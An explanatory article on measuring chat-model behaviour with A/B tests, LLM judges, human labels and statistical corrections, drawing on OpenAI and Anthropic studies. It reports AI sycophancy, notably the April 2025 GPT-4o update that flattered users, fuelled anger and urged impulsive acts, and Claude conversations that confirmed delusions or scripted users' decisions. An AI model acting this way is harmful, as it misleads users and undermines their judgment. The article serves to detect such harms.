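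Suppose a model is more likely to flatter if its previous reply was flattering. After a flattering reply, the old and new versions both flatter half the time. After a plain reply, the old version flatters 5% of the time and the new one 10%. In long conversations, the old version settles at a flattery rate of 9.1% and the new one at 16.7%, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. But if the new version writes the next reply in conversations the old version wrote, it flatters only 13.6% of the time. This replay would show a rise of 4.5 points, missing two fifths of the effect.

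The bias can also go in the opposite direction if the old version frustrated users or left a task half finished and the new one would not have. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, so the problem may be small for the behaviours they tracked. However, their labels covered only the last reply, and a simulated user may not react to a new model as a real user would. To learn how conversations develop when people use the new version from the start, the company has to give it to real users and measure its behaviour in those conversations.

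## Can a model's behaviour be measured in conversation logs?

A live A/B test records conversations that replay can't produce, but the logs don't label which replies flatter the user. To measure this behaviour, the company has to define it, have people label examples, run a judge model on conversations from both arms and average the results by user. If the behaviour is rare, even a judge that is right 99% of the time can make enough errors to hide the difference between two versions.

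### From a definition to a number for each user

Two people asked to label "flattery" without further instructions will often disagree. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, illustrates how much detail a usable definition needs. One of its measures, reality distortion potential, covers conversations that could lead a user to form false beliefs, and has four levels, from none to severe. In a mild case, the model flatters the user or leaves a small factual error uncorrected, and in a severe case it confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information. The measure excludes failed tasks, such as incorrect code, and role-play that the user knows is role-play. Medical and financial stakes raise the level. To set the boundaries between levels, the team had a language model invent borderline examples and ask a researcher to grade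 them.

People then use the definition to label a sample of conversations. Preferably, two people label each conversation independently, without knowing which arm it came from. They will still disagree sometimes. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians rating ChatGPT's replies to users in distress agreed on whether a reply was acceptable 71 to 77% of the time.

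The company uses some of the labelled conversations to adjust the judge's prompt and the rest to measure the judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is how often the judge flags a conversation that contains the behaviour. Specificity is how often it does not flag a conversation without the behaviour.

Finally, the judge scores conversations from both arms. The analyst calculates each user's share of flagged conversations, then averages these shares over the users in each arm. This average can be very different from the share of all conversations that were flagged. If the judge flags one of a user's 2 conversations and one of another user's 100, the average over users is 25.5%, but the share of all conversations is 2.0%. The company can use either metric if it chooses it before the test and bases the standard error on variation between users.

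### How the judge's errors shrink a difference

Let θ be the true share of conversations that show the behaviour. The judge correctly flags a share equal to sensitivity × θ and wrongly flags a share equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ). Adding the two and rearranging gives

flagged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive this equation for benchmark scores. In an A/B test, if the judge is equally accurate in both arms, the last term is the same in each and cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other. What remains is

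measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference.

Suppose a behaviour appears in 0.10% of conversations in the control arm and 0.12% in the treatment arm, a relative increase of 20%. The judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%. The table shows the judge's expected results for a million conversations from each arm.

| | Control arm | Treatment arm |
|---|---|---|
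| Conversations with the behaviour | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Correctly flagged | 800 | 960 |
| Wrongly flagged | 4,995 | 4,994 |
| All flagged | 5,795 | 5,954 |

The flagged rates are about 0.580% and 0.595%, so the 20% rise appears as a 2.7% rise. The absolute difference shrinks only from 0.020 to 0.016 percentage points, because it is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.795. But false alarms outnumber correct flags by more than five to one, and they add noise.

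If the conversations are independent, the sample-size rule gives about 440,000 conversations per arm to detect this rise with a perfect judge, and about 3.7 million with the imperfect one. False alarms cause most of the increase, so the company gains more by reducing them than by catching more cases. Raising the judge's specificity to 99.9% would reduce the requirement to about 1.2 million conversations per arm. If the judge caught every case but its specificity stayed at 99.5%, the test would still need 2.4 million.

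### When the judge errs more in one arm

All of this assumes the judge makes the same errors in both arms, and a new model version can easily break this assumption. Suppose the new version writes longer and warmer replies, and the judge wrongly flags 0.52% of its harmless conversations instead of 0.50%. The extra false alarms add 0.02 percentage points to the treatment arm's flagged rate, more than the 0.016 points from the real rise. Even if the behaviour had not become more common, a test with 3.7 million conversations per arm would show a significant increase about 94% of the time. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.48% instead, the real rise of a fifth would look like a slight fall.

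An A/A test can't reveal this problem, because the replies in both arms have the same style. The company also can't easily check for it by having people label random conversations, because they would have to read about two million harmless conversations from each arm to detect a difference between false-alarm rates of 0.50% and 0.52%.

The judge's accuracy also depends on the subject of the conversation. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) used Clio, a system that groups Claude conversations by topic, to look for errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers often wrongly flagged résumé advice and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a group of unrestricted role-play with sensitive themes, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The reference standard was another language model's rating, so some of these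 mistakes may be that model's. Still, if a new version attracted more Dungeons & Dragons players, the treatment arm would have more false alarms even if the judge's accuracy on each topic stayed the same.

Blinding the judge removes some causes of unequal error between the arms. The company hides the arm label, the model's name and anything else that identifies the version, and mixes conversations from both arms in one queue. It can't hide the length and style of the replies, which Lee and colleagues list among the factors that may influence a judge.

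The company also has to keep the judge's weights, prompt and settings the same throughout. If it upgrades the judge while the treatment arm is growing, the new judge will score a larger share of the treatment arm's conversations than of the control arm's. The simplest remedy is to score all the conversations again with one version. Changes in measurement can also distort comparisons across months. OpenAI warns that its future measurements of distress may not be comparable with past ones because its definitions and tools keep changing.

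### Correcting the judge with human labels

If the company knows the judge's error rates, it can solve the equation for the true rate:

θ = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. Lee and colleagues apply it to models used as judges and add a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. For a rare behaviour, that uncertainty can be larger than the behaviour's rate. If people check 1,000 harmless conversations to estimate a specificity of 99.5%, the estimate has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, more than twice the 0.10% that the company is trying to measure.

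Human labels are sometimes more useful without a judge model. Lee and colleagues tested seven judge models on votes from Chatbot Arena and found none accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have a lower variance than a plain average of the same number of human labels. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85% on both to achieve a lower variance, even if the behaviour appears in half of all replies. If it appears in 0.1% of replies, the judge needs about 99.9%.

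Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two kinds of labels differently. People label a random sample of conversations from each arm, and the judge scores both that sample and a much larger number of unlabelled conversations. The estimate for one arm is

Ȳ + λ(f̄ᵤ − f̄ₗ),

where Ȳ is the average human label, f̄ᵤ is the judge's average score on the unlabelled conversations, f̄ₗ is its average score on the labelled ones, and λ is a number that the analyst chooses to make the variance as small as possible. The analyst calculates this for each arm and subtracts.

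Suppose people find flattery in 9% of 1,000 conversations from the treatment arm. The judge flags 11% of the same conversations and 12% of another 100,000. With λ = 1, the estimate is 9 + (12 − 11) = 10%. The judge overstates flattery by two points in the labelled sample, and its higher rate in the larger sample shows that the labelled conversations contained slightly less flattery than usual.

Prediction-powered inference uses separate human labels for each arm, so the judge can be wrong more often in one arm without biasing the comparison, as long as the labelled conversations are a random sample of that arm. Lee and colleagues show that reusing an old labelled set can bias the estimate if the behaviour was more or less common in that set, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid as long as the judge's error rates haven't changed. Prediction-powered inference is the safer choice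 for an A/B test with fresh random labels from both arms.

Prediction-powered inference works much like CUPED, with the judge's score as the covariate. If there are far more unlabelled conversations than labelled ones, it removes a fraction ρ² of the variance, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. A correlation of 0.8 reduces the number of human labels needed by 64%. But in the example with rates of 0.10% and 0.12%, the correlation is only about 0.35, because most of the judge's flags are false alarms. The method would remove about 12% of the variance, and people would still have to label almost 390,000 conversations from each arm.

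For a behaviour this rare, human readers should spend most of their time on flagged conversations. If people read everything the judge flags and discard the false alarms, only the correct flags remain, at 0.080% of conversations in one arm and 0.096% in the other. Detecting that difference takes about 550,000 conversations per arm, of which people read roughly 3,200. Checking the flags also removes the bias from unequal false alarms, provided the readers don't know which arm a conversation came from.

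Reading the flagged conversations doesn't find the cases that the judge missed. If the new version's flattery were subtler and the judge caught only two thirds of it instead of 80%, correct flags would make up 0.080% of conversations in both arms, and the measured rise would disappear. The company can also read a sample of unflagged conversations, giving each one a larger weight, but only about one in 5,000 would contain flattery. A judge with a lower threshold would miss fewer cases but flag more conversations for the company to read.

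### Predicting star ratings for a coding agent

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, used a method they call PULSE, which includes prediction-powered inference, in live tests of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. After the agent finished each piece of work, users saw a prompt in the chat window for a rating of one to five stars. The study covered more than 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users, but users rated only about 5% of interactions, which left 1,747 rated sessions.

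The researchers trained a random forest, a machine-learning model made of many decision trees, to predict the missing ratings. Its 15 inputs included the user's tone, the type of task, signs that the agent had misunderstood an instruction, and whether the agent had pushed its code to the user's repository. Its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.29. Three language models that read the full sessions did worse, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.23, and tended to give lower ratings than users did.

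The tests compared underlying models, an agent with and without a visible plan, and two settings for how soon the agent summarized its earlier work. Users rated the agent 5.86% higher with Claude Sonnet 4 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 95% interval was −3.95% to 11.78% using human ratings alone and 1.99% to 8.06% with predicted ratings added. In a separate test, users rated the agent 7.83% lower with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4. They also sent 32% fewer messages with GPT-5, which Chen and colleagues interpret as users giving up earlier. Showing the plan raised ratings by 3.1%.

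Across the experiments, PULSE narrowed the intervals by 39.5% on average, but a correlation of 0.29 should narrow them by only about 4%. A reduction of 39.5% would require a correlation of about 0.8. One possible explanation for the discrepancy is that the random forest was trained on some of the same ratings that were later used to correct it. Its predictions would then fit those ratings too well, making the intervals too narrow. Cross-fitting, as in MLRATE, would prevent this.

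The rated sessions weren't a random sample either, because users chose whether to rate. They contained noticeably more messages than unrated sessions, although most of the other inputs differed little. Chen and colleagues also assigned each conversation to a version separately, so one person could use both versions. A star rating measures approval, so it is an engagement metric, but the same formula works for a behaviour metric if human labels of the agent's conduct replace the stars.

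### Rates of distress in ChatGPT

Companies have so far published log measurements mostly as overall rates, not as comparisons between randomly assigned arms. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of severe distress, and how often an updated GPT-5 gave them replies that didn't fully follow the company's guidelines for such conversations.

| Sign in the conversation | Users in a week | Messages | Fall in undesired replies, live traffic | Fall in undesired replies, rated by clinicians |
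|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 42% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares came to roughly 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI calls the rates initial estimates that may change materially, and says that its system has to tolerate some false alarms to detect enough real cases. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000, the measured rate would be 0.01% even if nobody were in distress.

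The first two columns of figures describe users, and only the last two describe the model. Of those two, the live-traffic figures compare the update with the August 15 version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o on conversations chosen to be difficult. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that error rates on its deliberately hard tests don't represent ordinary traffic.

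OpenAI doesn't say that it randomly assigned users to produce its live-traffic figures. It observed the 65% fall in undesired replies about suicide and self-harm while rolling out other safeguards along with the new model, so the model may not account for the whole fall. Even a randomized test should count undesired replies across all users in each arm, not just those who mention distress, because a warmer model might lead more people to mention it.

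### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Besides reality distortion potential, they measured value judgment distortion potential, where users hand their moral judgments to the model, and action distortion potential, where users let it make or script personal decisions. The researchers say "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user believed or did afterwards.

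A small model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233 for a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to grade. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of all conversations, and the other two kinds were rarer. Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%, for example by sending a message the model had drafted and then regretting it. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

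With so many conversations, sampling error is only about 0.004 percentage points either side of the reported 0.076%. The judge's error could be much larger. One person graded 50 conversations on seven scales, and Opus 4.5 gave the same grade 74% of the time and a grade within one level 96% of the time. Fifty conversations are too few to show whether the judge's false-alarm rate is low enough to measure such a rare behaviour. Even if all fifty had been harmless and the judge had flagged none, its false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 5.8%. Applied to the 7% of conversations that passed the screening, that rate would produce false alarms in 0.43% of all conversations, more than five times the reported rate. The screening model also missed about 12% of moderate and severe cases, which lowers the estimate. Sharma and colleagues say that the rates are not high-precision estimates.

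They also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the increase took place over several months, and the people who gave ratings may have changed, or become more willing to discuss personal problems. The study can't separate these explanations from an effect of the new models. If Anthropic had kept some randomly chosen users on the old model over the same months, it could have compared them directly with users on the new ones.

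Among the rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs also received a higher share. The share was lower than average in conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so they don't show whether the same users would have preferred a different reply.

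Two of the study's three measures depend heavily on what the user does. A new version could raise value judgment distortion potential by giving more moral verdicts or by attracting more people who ask for them. A metric for the model's behaviour alone would need a narrower definition, such as whether the model gives a verdict when a user asks for one.

### What privacy leaves out

The study used Clio, which Anthropic built so that analysts could find patterns in users' conversations without reading them. A language model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes descriptions that still contain private information.

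In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio recovered the original topics with 94% accuracy. An audit based on 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final descriptions. But Tamkin and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information might be extracted from such summaries. They also say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviours, because of the minimum group size. Their published results leave out business customers, so those results can't show how a new version behaves in company accounts.

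For an A/B test, the judge can run inside the secure system and export only a score, the arm and a scrambled user identifier. These are enough to average scores by user, so the test doesn't need descriptions of groups. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation in isolation, so they could not see how many conversations came from the same person or whether someone's beliefs changed over several weeks.

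Human labels are harder to reconcile with privacy because somebody has to read the conversations. Sharma and colleagues took their 50 validation conversations from those that users had submitted with a rating. If a company is allowed to read only such conversations, the ones it labels aren't a random sample of either arm, and prediction-powered inference no longer guarantees an unbiased comparison. The company could ask randomly chosen users in both arms for permission to read their conversations, but people who discuss their mental health or marriage may be the least likely to agree.

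## How far should a significant result be believed?

Even an accurate metric and a valid test sometimes produce a significant result by chance. The documentation of Optimizely, a company that sells testing software, equated a 90% significance threshold with a 10% error rate, one of many such mistakes that Kohavi and colleagues list. At that threshold, 10% of useless changes give a significant result, but the share of significant results that come from useless changes can be much higher, depending on how many of a company's tested ideas work.

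### How many ideas work

Kohavi and colleagues collected estimates of this share: 33% at Microsoft, 15% at Bing, 10% at Google Ads and 8% for Airbnb's search team. The Microsoft figure counts ideas that improved their target metric. Kohavi and colleagues describe success more generally as an improvement to the overall evaluation criterion that the company believed was real, and they warn that companies may count differently. An idea can improve its target metric without improving the overall criterion, so the figures are only a rough guide.

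A company can't observe its success rate directly. It observes its win rate, the share of tests with a significant improvement, which includes some false positives and leaves out real improvements that the tests missed. At the usual two-sided 5% level, a change with no effect has a 2.5% chance of looking like a significant improvement. If g is the share of ideas that truly work, then

win rate = power × g + 0.025 × (1 − g).

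Solving for g, the true success rate, gives (win rate − 0.025)/(power − 0.025). With a win rate of 10%, g is 9.7% if the tests have 80% power and 15.8% if they have 50% power. Kohavi and Chen estimate true success rates from win rates at Expedia and Optimizely. Repeating doubtful tests also helps. In a note on the earlier paper, Kohavi says that Airbnb's search team used a p-value threshold of 1% and repeated any test whose p-value fell between 1% and 10%.

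### The chance that a win is false

Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 truly work and 900 do nothing. With 80% power, the tests detect 80 of the good ideas. About 22.5 of the useless ones also show a significant improvement. Of the 102.5 wins, 22% are therefore false. With 20% power, the tests detect only 20 good ideas but produce the same 22.5 false wins, so 53% of the wins are false. Kohavi and colleagues call this share the false positive risk:

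0.025 × (1 − g) / [0.025 × (1 − g) + power × g].

The table gives the risk for each success rate, rounded to whole percentages.

| Source of the success rate | Share of ideas that work | Risk at 20% power | Risk at 50% power | Risk at 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 20% | 9% | 6% |
| Bing | 15% | 41% | 22% | 15% |
| Google Ads | 10% | 53% | 31% | 22% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 59% | 37% | 26% |

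These figures are averages over all significant improvements, and results close to the threshold are less reliable. If 10% of ideas work and the tests have 80% power, an improvement with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has about a 65% chance of being false, while one with a p-value of 0.001 has about a 4% chance. The calculation assumes that every unsuccessful idea has no effect. A harmful idea is less likely to look like an improvement, but launching it by mistake does more damage.

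Extra comparisons raise the risk further. Daley and colleagues point out that analysts' time used to limit how many metrics, breakdowns and time windows a team could search. With an AI agent, each extra comparison takes seconds. The formula assumes one comparison per idea, so it understates the risk if a team reports only the best of many.

### Why winning estimates are too large

Even if a significant improvement is real, its measured size is probably too large. Suppose the true effect is 1.12 standard errors, which gives the test 20% power. The result is significant only if random error raises the estimate above 1.96 standard errors, so the average significant estimate is about 2.5 standard errors, more than twice the true effect. If the true effect is 2.8 standard errors, which gives 80% power, the average significant estimate is only about 12% too large.

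Statistically significant estimates tend to exaggerate the true effect, a bias called the winner's curse. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that the bias grows with the noise and the selection threshold, and shrinks as the true effect gets larger. Choosing the best of many candidates, such as the 24 versions tested for Copilot, creates a similar bias. When power falls below 10%, even the sign of a significant estimate becomes unreliable, and the chance that it is wrong rises towards 50%.

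The problem gets worse when a company adds up the measured gains of everything it launched. Suppose it tests 1,000 changes whose true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2%. Each test has a standard error of 0.4%, and the company launches every change whose measured gain is significant, meaning above 0.78%. It launches about 40 changes. Their measured gains average 0.96% and add up to about 38%, but their true gains average 0.19% and add up to less than 8%.

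*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) notes that running more experiments doesn't remove this bias, because selection pushes the errors of the launched changes in the same direction. The bias can also affect budgets. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), a paper from Amazon, says that many companies divide resources among product groups according to the total gains of their launches. A group could then get credit for running noisy tests.

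Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, developed a correction for such totals at Airbnb. For a change with true effect a, standard error s and launch threshold c, luck adds an expected

s × φ((c − a)/s)

to the total, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The amount is largest when the true effect is close to the threshold, because luck then most often decides whether the company launches the change. The analyst adds up these amounts over all tested changes, including those the company didn't launch, and subtracts the sum from the measured total. In the example, the sum is about 31%, which leaves the correct total of just under 8%.

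The correction depends on the true effects, which nobody knows. If the analyst uses the measured effects instead, the correction in this example is about 45%, and the corrected total is −7%. Noise spreads the measured effects more widely than the true ones and puts too many of them near the threshold. Using measured effects works better when the standard errors are small compared with the true effects.

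In *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*, the statistician Andrew Gelman replied to a reader who doubted that Airbnb's method was very effective. He suggested using a multilevel model instead, which estimates the spread of true effects from all the experiments together and uses it to correct each experiment's estimate.

### Shrinking an estimate towards the average

Empirical Bayes shrinkage does this in a simple form. Suppose the true effects of a company's changes follow a bell curve with mean M and standard deviation τ. This curve is the prior, which describes what the company can expect of a change before testing it. The measured effect d equals the true effect plus independent noise with standard error s, so the variance of d across changes is τ² + s². The covariance between the true and measured effects is τ², because the noise is unrelated to the true effect.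 The best prediction of the true effect is therefore a straight line with slope τ²/(τ² + s²), for the same reason that CUPED uses a covariance divided by a variance:

estimated true effect = M + [τ²/(τ² + s²)] × (d − M).

With M = 0, τ = 0.2% and s = 0.4%, as in the example above, the slope is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.16) = 0.2, so a measured gain of 0.9% gives an estimated true gain of 0.18%. The measured gain is 2.25 standard errors from zero and has a p-value of 0.024, yet about four fifths of it is probably luck. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of τs/√(τ² + s²), or about 0.18%, so there is a 16% chance that the change makes the metric worse.

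If the prior matches the real distribution of effects, the company can launch the changes with the largest estimates and add up those estimates without bias. *Overcoming the winner's curse* proves this for a bell-curve prior.

A company can fit the prior to its past experiments by subtracting the variance due to noise from the variance of the measured effects, which gives τ². If past estimates had a standard deviation of 0.45% and standard errors of 0.4%, then τ is √(0.45² − 0.4²), or about 0.2%. The past experiments must include the failures, because the launched changes alone would overstate the typical effect.

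*Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) reviews more flexible methods. One is maximum likelihood, in which the analyst chooses the prior that makes the past estimates most probable. Each experiment can have its own standard error. In another method, the analyst randomly splits each experiment into two smaller ones and measures how well the estimate from one half predicts the estimate from the other. This method requires no assumption about the shape of the prior.

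### When a few changes have very large effects

The formula above shrinks every measured effect by the same proportion, which is wrong if most changes do almost nothing and a few have large effects. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, found this pattern in 1,466 Bing experiments with an average of 19 million users each. The measured effects on the share of successful search sessions had a standard deviation of 0.063%. The middle half of a normal distribution with that standard deviation would span about 0.085%, but the middle half of the measured effects spanned only 0.036%. The largest measured gain was 1.525%, about 24 standard deviations. According to *The inequality of A/B testing*, which quotes the later published version of the paper, the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's historical gains.

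Azevedo and colleagues describe such effects with a Student t-distribution, which resembles a bell curve but has fatter tails, so extreme values are much more likely. In their 2019 paper, they calculate which changes Bing should launch under this prior if each test has a standard error of 0.0224%. If launching has a fixed cost equivalent to a gain of 0.01%, Bing should require a measured gain of at least 2.39 standard errors, or 0.054%, which means that a measured gain of 0.054% shrinks to an estimate of 0.01%. With a cost of 0.05%, the requirement is 3.61 standard errors, or 0.081%. The table compares these estimates with those from a normal (bell-curve) prior with roughly the same mean and variance as the Bing data.

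| Measured gain | Estimate, fat-tailed prior | Estimate, normal prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.054% | 0.010% | 0.021% |
| 0.081% | 0.050% | 0.031% |

Under the fat-tailed prior, the smaller gain is mostly luck and the larger one is mostly real. If launching costs nothing, Bing should launch any idea with a gain above 0.47 standard errors, far below the usual threshold of 1.96. The threshold is above zero because the average idea at Bing slightly worsened short-run metrics.

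*Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing* (2026) reports a similar problem on another platform. Under its normal prior, about one experiment in 100 should change a metric by more than 20%, but such effects appeared more often, sometimes with small standard errors. The post suggests a mixture of two kinds of change, one with small effects and one with large.

Fat tails also affect how large a test should be. Azevedo and colleagues conclude that Bing would do better to test more ideas with fewer users each, because a small test is enough to find the rare large gains. They estimate that testing 20% more ideas would raise the expected benefit by about 18%. A company loses little by missing small gains if a few large ones make up most of the total. Missing small harms matters more if they add up for users over many releases.

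### Does a prior for product changes fit a retrained model?

A prior fitted to button colours and ranking tweaks may not suit a new model version, which can change every reply. Suppose the share of flattering replies rises by 0.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.4 points. With τ = 0.2 points, as before, the estimated rise is 0.18 points. If retraining typically changes flattery by more, so that τ is 0.8 points, the slope is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.72 points, four times the harm estimated with the smaller τ.

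A company could address this by fitting the prior only to past model updates, but it has far fewer of these. If 24 past updates gave estimates with a standard deviation of 0.447 points and standard errors of 0.4 points, the best guess for τ would be 0.2 points. But the 95% interval for τ would run from zero to about 0.48 points, so the estimated rise in flattery could be anywhere from zero to 0.53 points. Twenty-four updates would also provide very little evidence about rare, extreme effects.

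The Bing data show that a prior fitted to one metric may not suit another, even for the same set of changes. The tails were extremely fat for short-run metrics such as successful sessions, but much thinner for the two long-run engagement metrics. The largest gains and losses can also differ in size. For successful sessions, the largest measured gain was 1.525% and the largest loss 0.220%, whereas for another short-run metric they were 5.9% and 13.0%. Each behaviour metric therefore needs its own prior, which may have to allow for rises and falls of different sizes.

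### Estimating a harm and deciding about it

Shrinkage gives the best single guess, but a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how bad the harm might be. Suppose the company considers a rise in flattery of more than 0.3 points unacceptable. In the example with τ = 0.2 points, the estimated rise is 0.18 points, but there is about a 25% chance that the true rise is above the 0.3-point limit.

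Let q be the probability that the rise is unacceptable, and suppose that releasing an unacceptable version costs K times as much as holding back an acceptable one. The expected cost of release is Kq, and the expected cost of holding the version back is 1 − q. The company should hold it back if

q > 1/(1 + K).

If q is 25%, this means holding the version back when K is more than 3. A product team testing a new button might reasonably set K below 1 and launch the button.

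This is a reason to treat gains and harms differently when deciding, but estimates of harm should still be shrunk. If the company used the full 0.9 points as its estimate, it would exaggerate the harm and couldn't weigh it properly against the version's benefits. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compare corrections for the winner's curse and likewise find that the right one depends on the decision-maker's goal.

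### Many small regressions

Statsig's *Cumulative impact versus big wins*, a blog post from a testing company, illustrates how losses add up. A team that ships 80 changes that each improve a metric by 1%, and 20 that each worsen it by 2%, ends up 48% ahead, compared with 122% without the 20 losses. Many tests can detect a 2% loss, but model updates could have much smaller effects.

Suppose 1% of users meet some unwanted behaviour, and each of the next 20 model versions raises this share by 0.02 percentage points. The company tests each version against the one before it, with 100,000 users per arm. The standard error in the first test is about 0.045 points, more than twice the rise, and each test has only about a 6% chance of finding a significant increase. Over the 20 releases, the company can expect about 1.2 significant increases, compared with 0.5 if nothing had changed. It could easily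 dismiss one as chance, or shrink the measured rise to almost nothing, even though the share of affected users has grown from 1% to 1.4%.

Testing the twentieth version directly against the original, with the same number of users, would show a difference of about eight standard errors. Comparing each version only with the previous one hides the rise because the baseline gets worse along with the product.

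Non-inferiority margins have the same weakness, since the losses they allow can add up. To limit the total rise over 20 releases to 0.2 points, the company could set a margin of 0.01 points per release. By the sample-size rule, each test would then need about 16 million users per arm.

The company can also learn by combining all 20 results, significant or not. The measured rises add up to about 0.4 points on average, with a standard error of 0.22 points. This is not quite significant, but it is much stronger evidence than any single test provides. The mean M of a fitted prior reflects this evidence. If the company instead assumes that M is zero, it shrinks every small regression towards no change and discards the evidence of a trend.

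Changes add up like this only if they tend to go in the same direction. If each version were equally likely to raise or lower the rate by 0.02 points, the typical net change after 20 releases would be about 0.09 points. A steady rise is more likely if the company keeps choosing versions by a metric that tends to rise with the unwanted behaviour.

### More sensitive alarms and their cost

A company can catch more harms by fitting a separate prior to them or by accepting weaker evidence before it investigates, but either change will also raise more false alarms. *In defense of false positives (why you can't fail with A/B tests)* (2014) argues that false positives matter little when a team is optimizing user metrics, because deploying a useless change does much less damage than approving a useless drug. Kohavi and Chen argue that false positives are expensive in many software domains. With a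 harm metric, a company delays or rejects a good model after a false positive and releases a harmful one after a false negative.

Suppose a company makes 1,000 comparisons on harm metrics. In 100 of them the new version causes a real harm of 2.8 standard errors, and in the other 900 it has no effect. The table compares the usual rule, which gives each harmless comparison a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, with two alternatives. In the last row, whenever a test raises an alarm, the company repeats it on the same number of new users and acts only if the second test also raises an alarm.

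| Rule | Real harms found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One test, 2.5% chance of a false alarm | 80 | 23 |
| One test, 10% chance of a false alarm | 94 | 90 |
| Two tests, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm | 88 | 9 |

The looser threshold alone finds 14 more harms but quadruples the false alarms, so nearly half of all alarms are false. Combined with a repeat test, it finds more harms than the usual rule and raises fewer false alarms. Airbnb's search team also repeated its borderline tests. Kohavi and Chen propose a similar procedure that extends only selected experiments, and report fewer false positives and more power for a small increase in running time.

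With the looser threshold, the company will repeat many tests of harmless versions. If it measures a harmless version on 20 independent metrics, it will get at least one false alarm 88% of the time, compared with 40% under the usual rule. Almost every release would have to wait for a second test, which would also expose more users to the suspected version. The company can reduce these delays by using the looser threshold only for a few serious behaviours. It should choose these behaviours and their priors before the test, because a team that wants to release a model could otherwise pick a prior that makes a measured harm seem unlikely to be real.

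## When do engagement metrics mislead?

An engagement metric can mislead when it really does rise, but for a reason that is bad for users. Repeat tests and stricter thresholds don't help here, because they protect against chance results. In April 2025, users in an A/B test liked a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI withdrew it within days of its release because it flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

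### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, software scores each reply on several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also gave the model fresher data and changed how it used memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

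Together, the changes seem to have made the model more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Changes that seem safe individually can have this effect when combined. In an invented example, the primary signal subtracts 10 points from a flattering reply, and each of three new signals adds 4. Adding one new signal leaves a penalty of 6 points, so training still discourages flattery, but adding all three produces a reward of 2 points, so training encourages it.

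The offline evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation that measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive signals from users and decided to launch.

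The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as expected. The company changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily in future.

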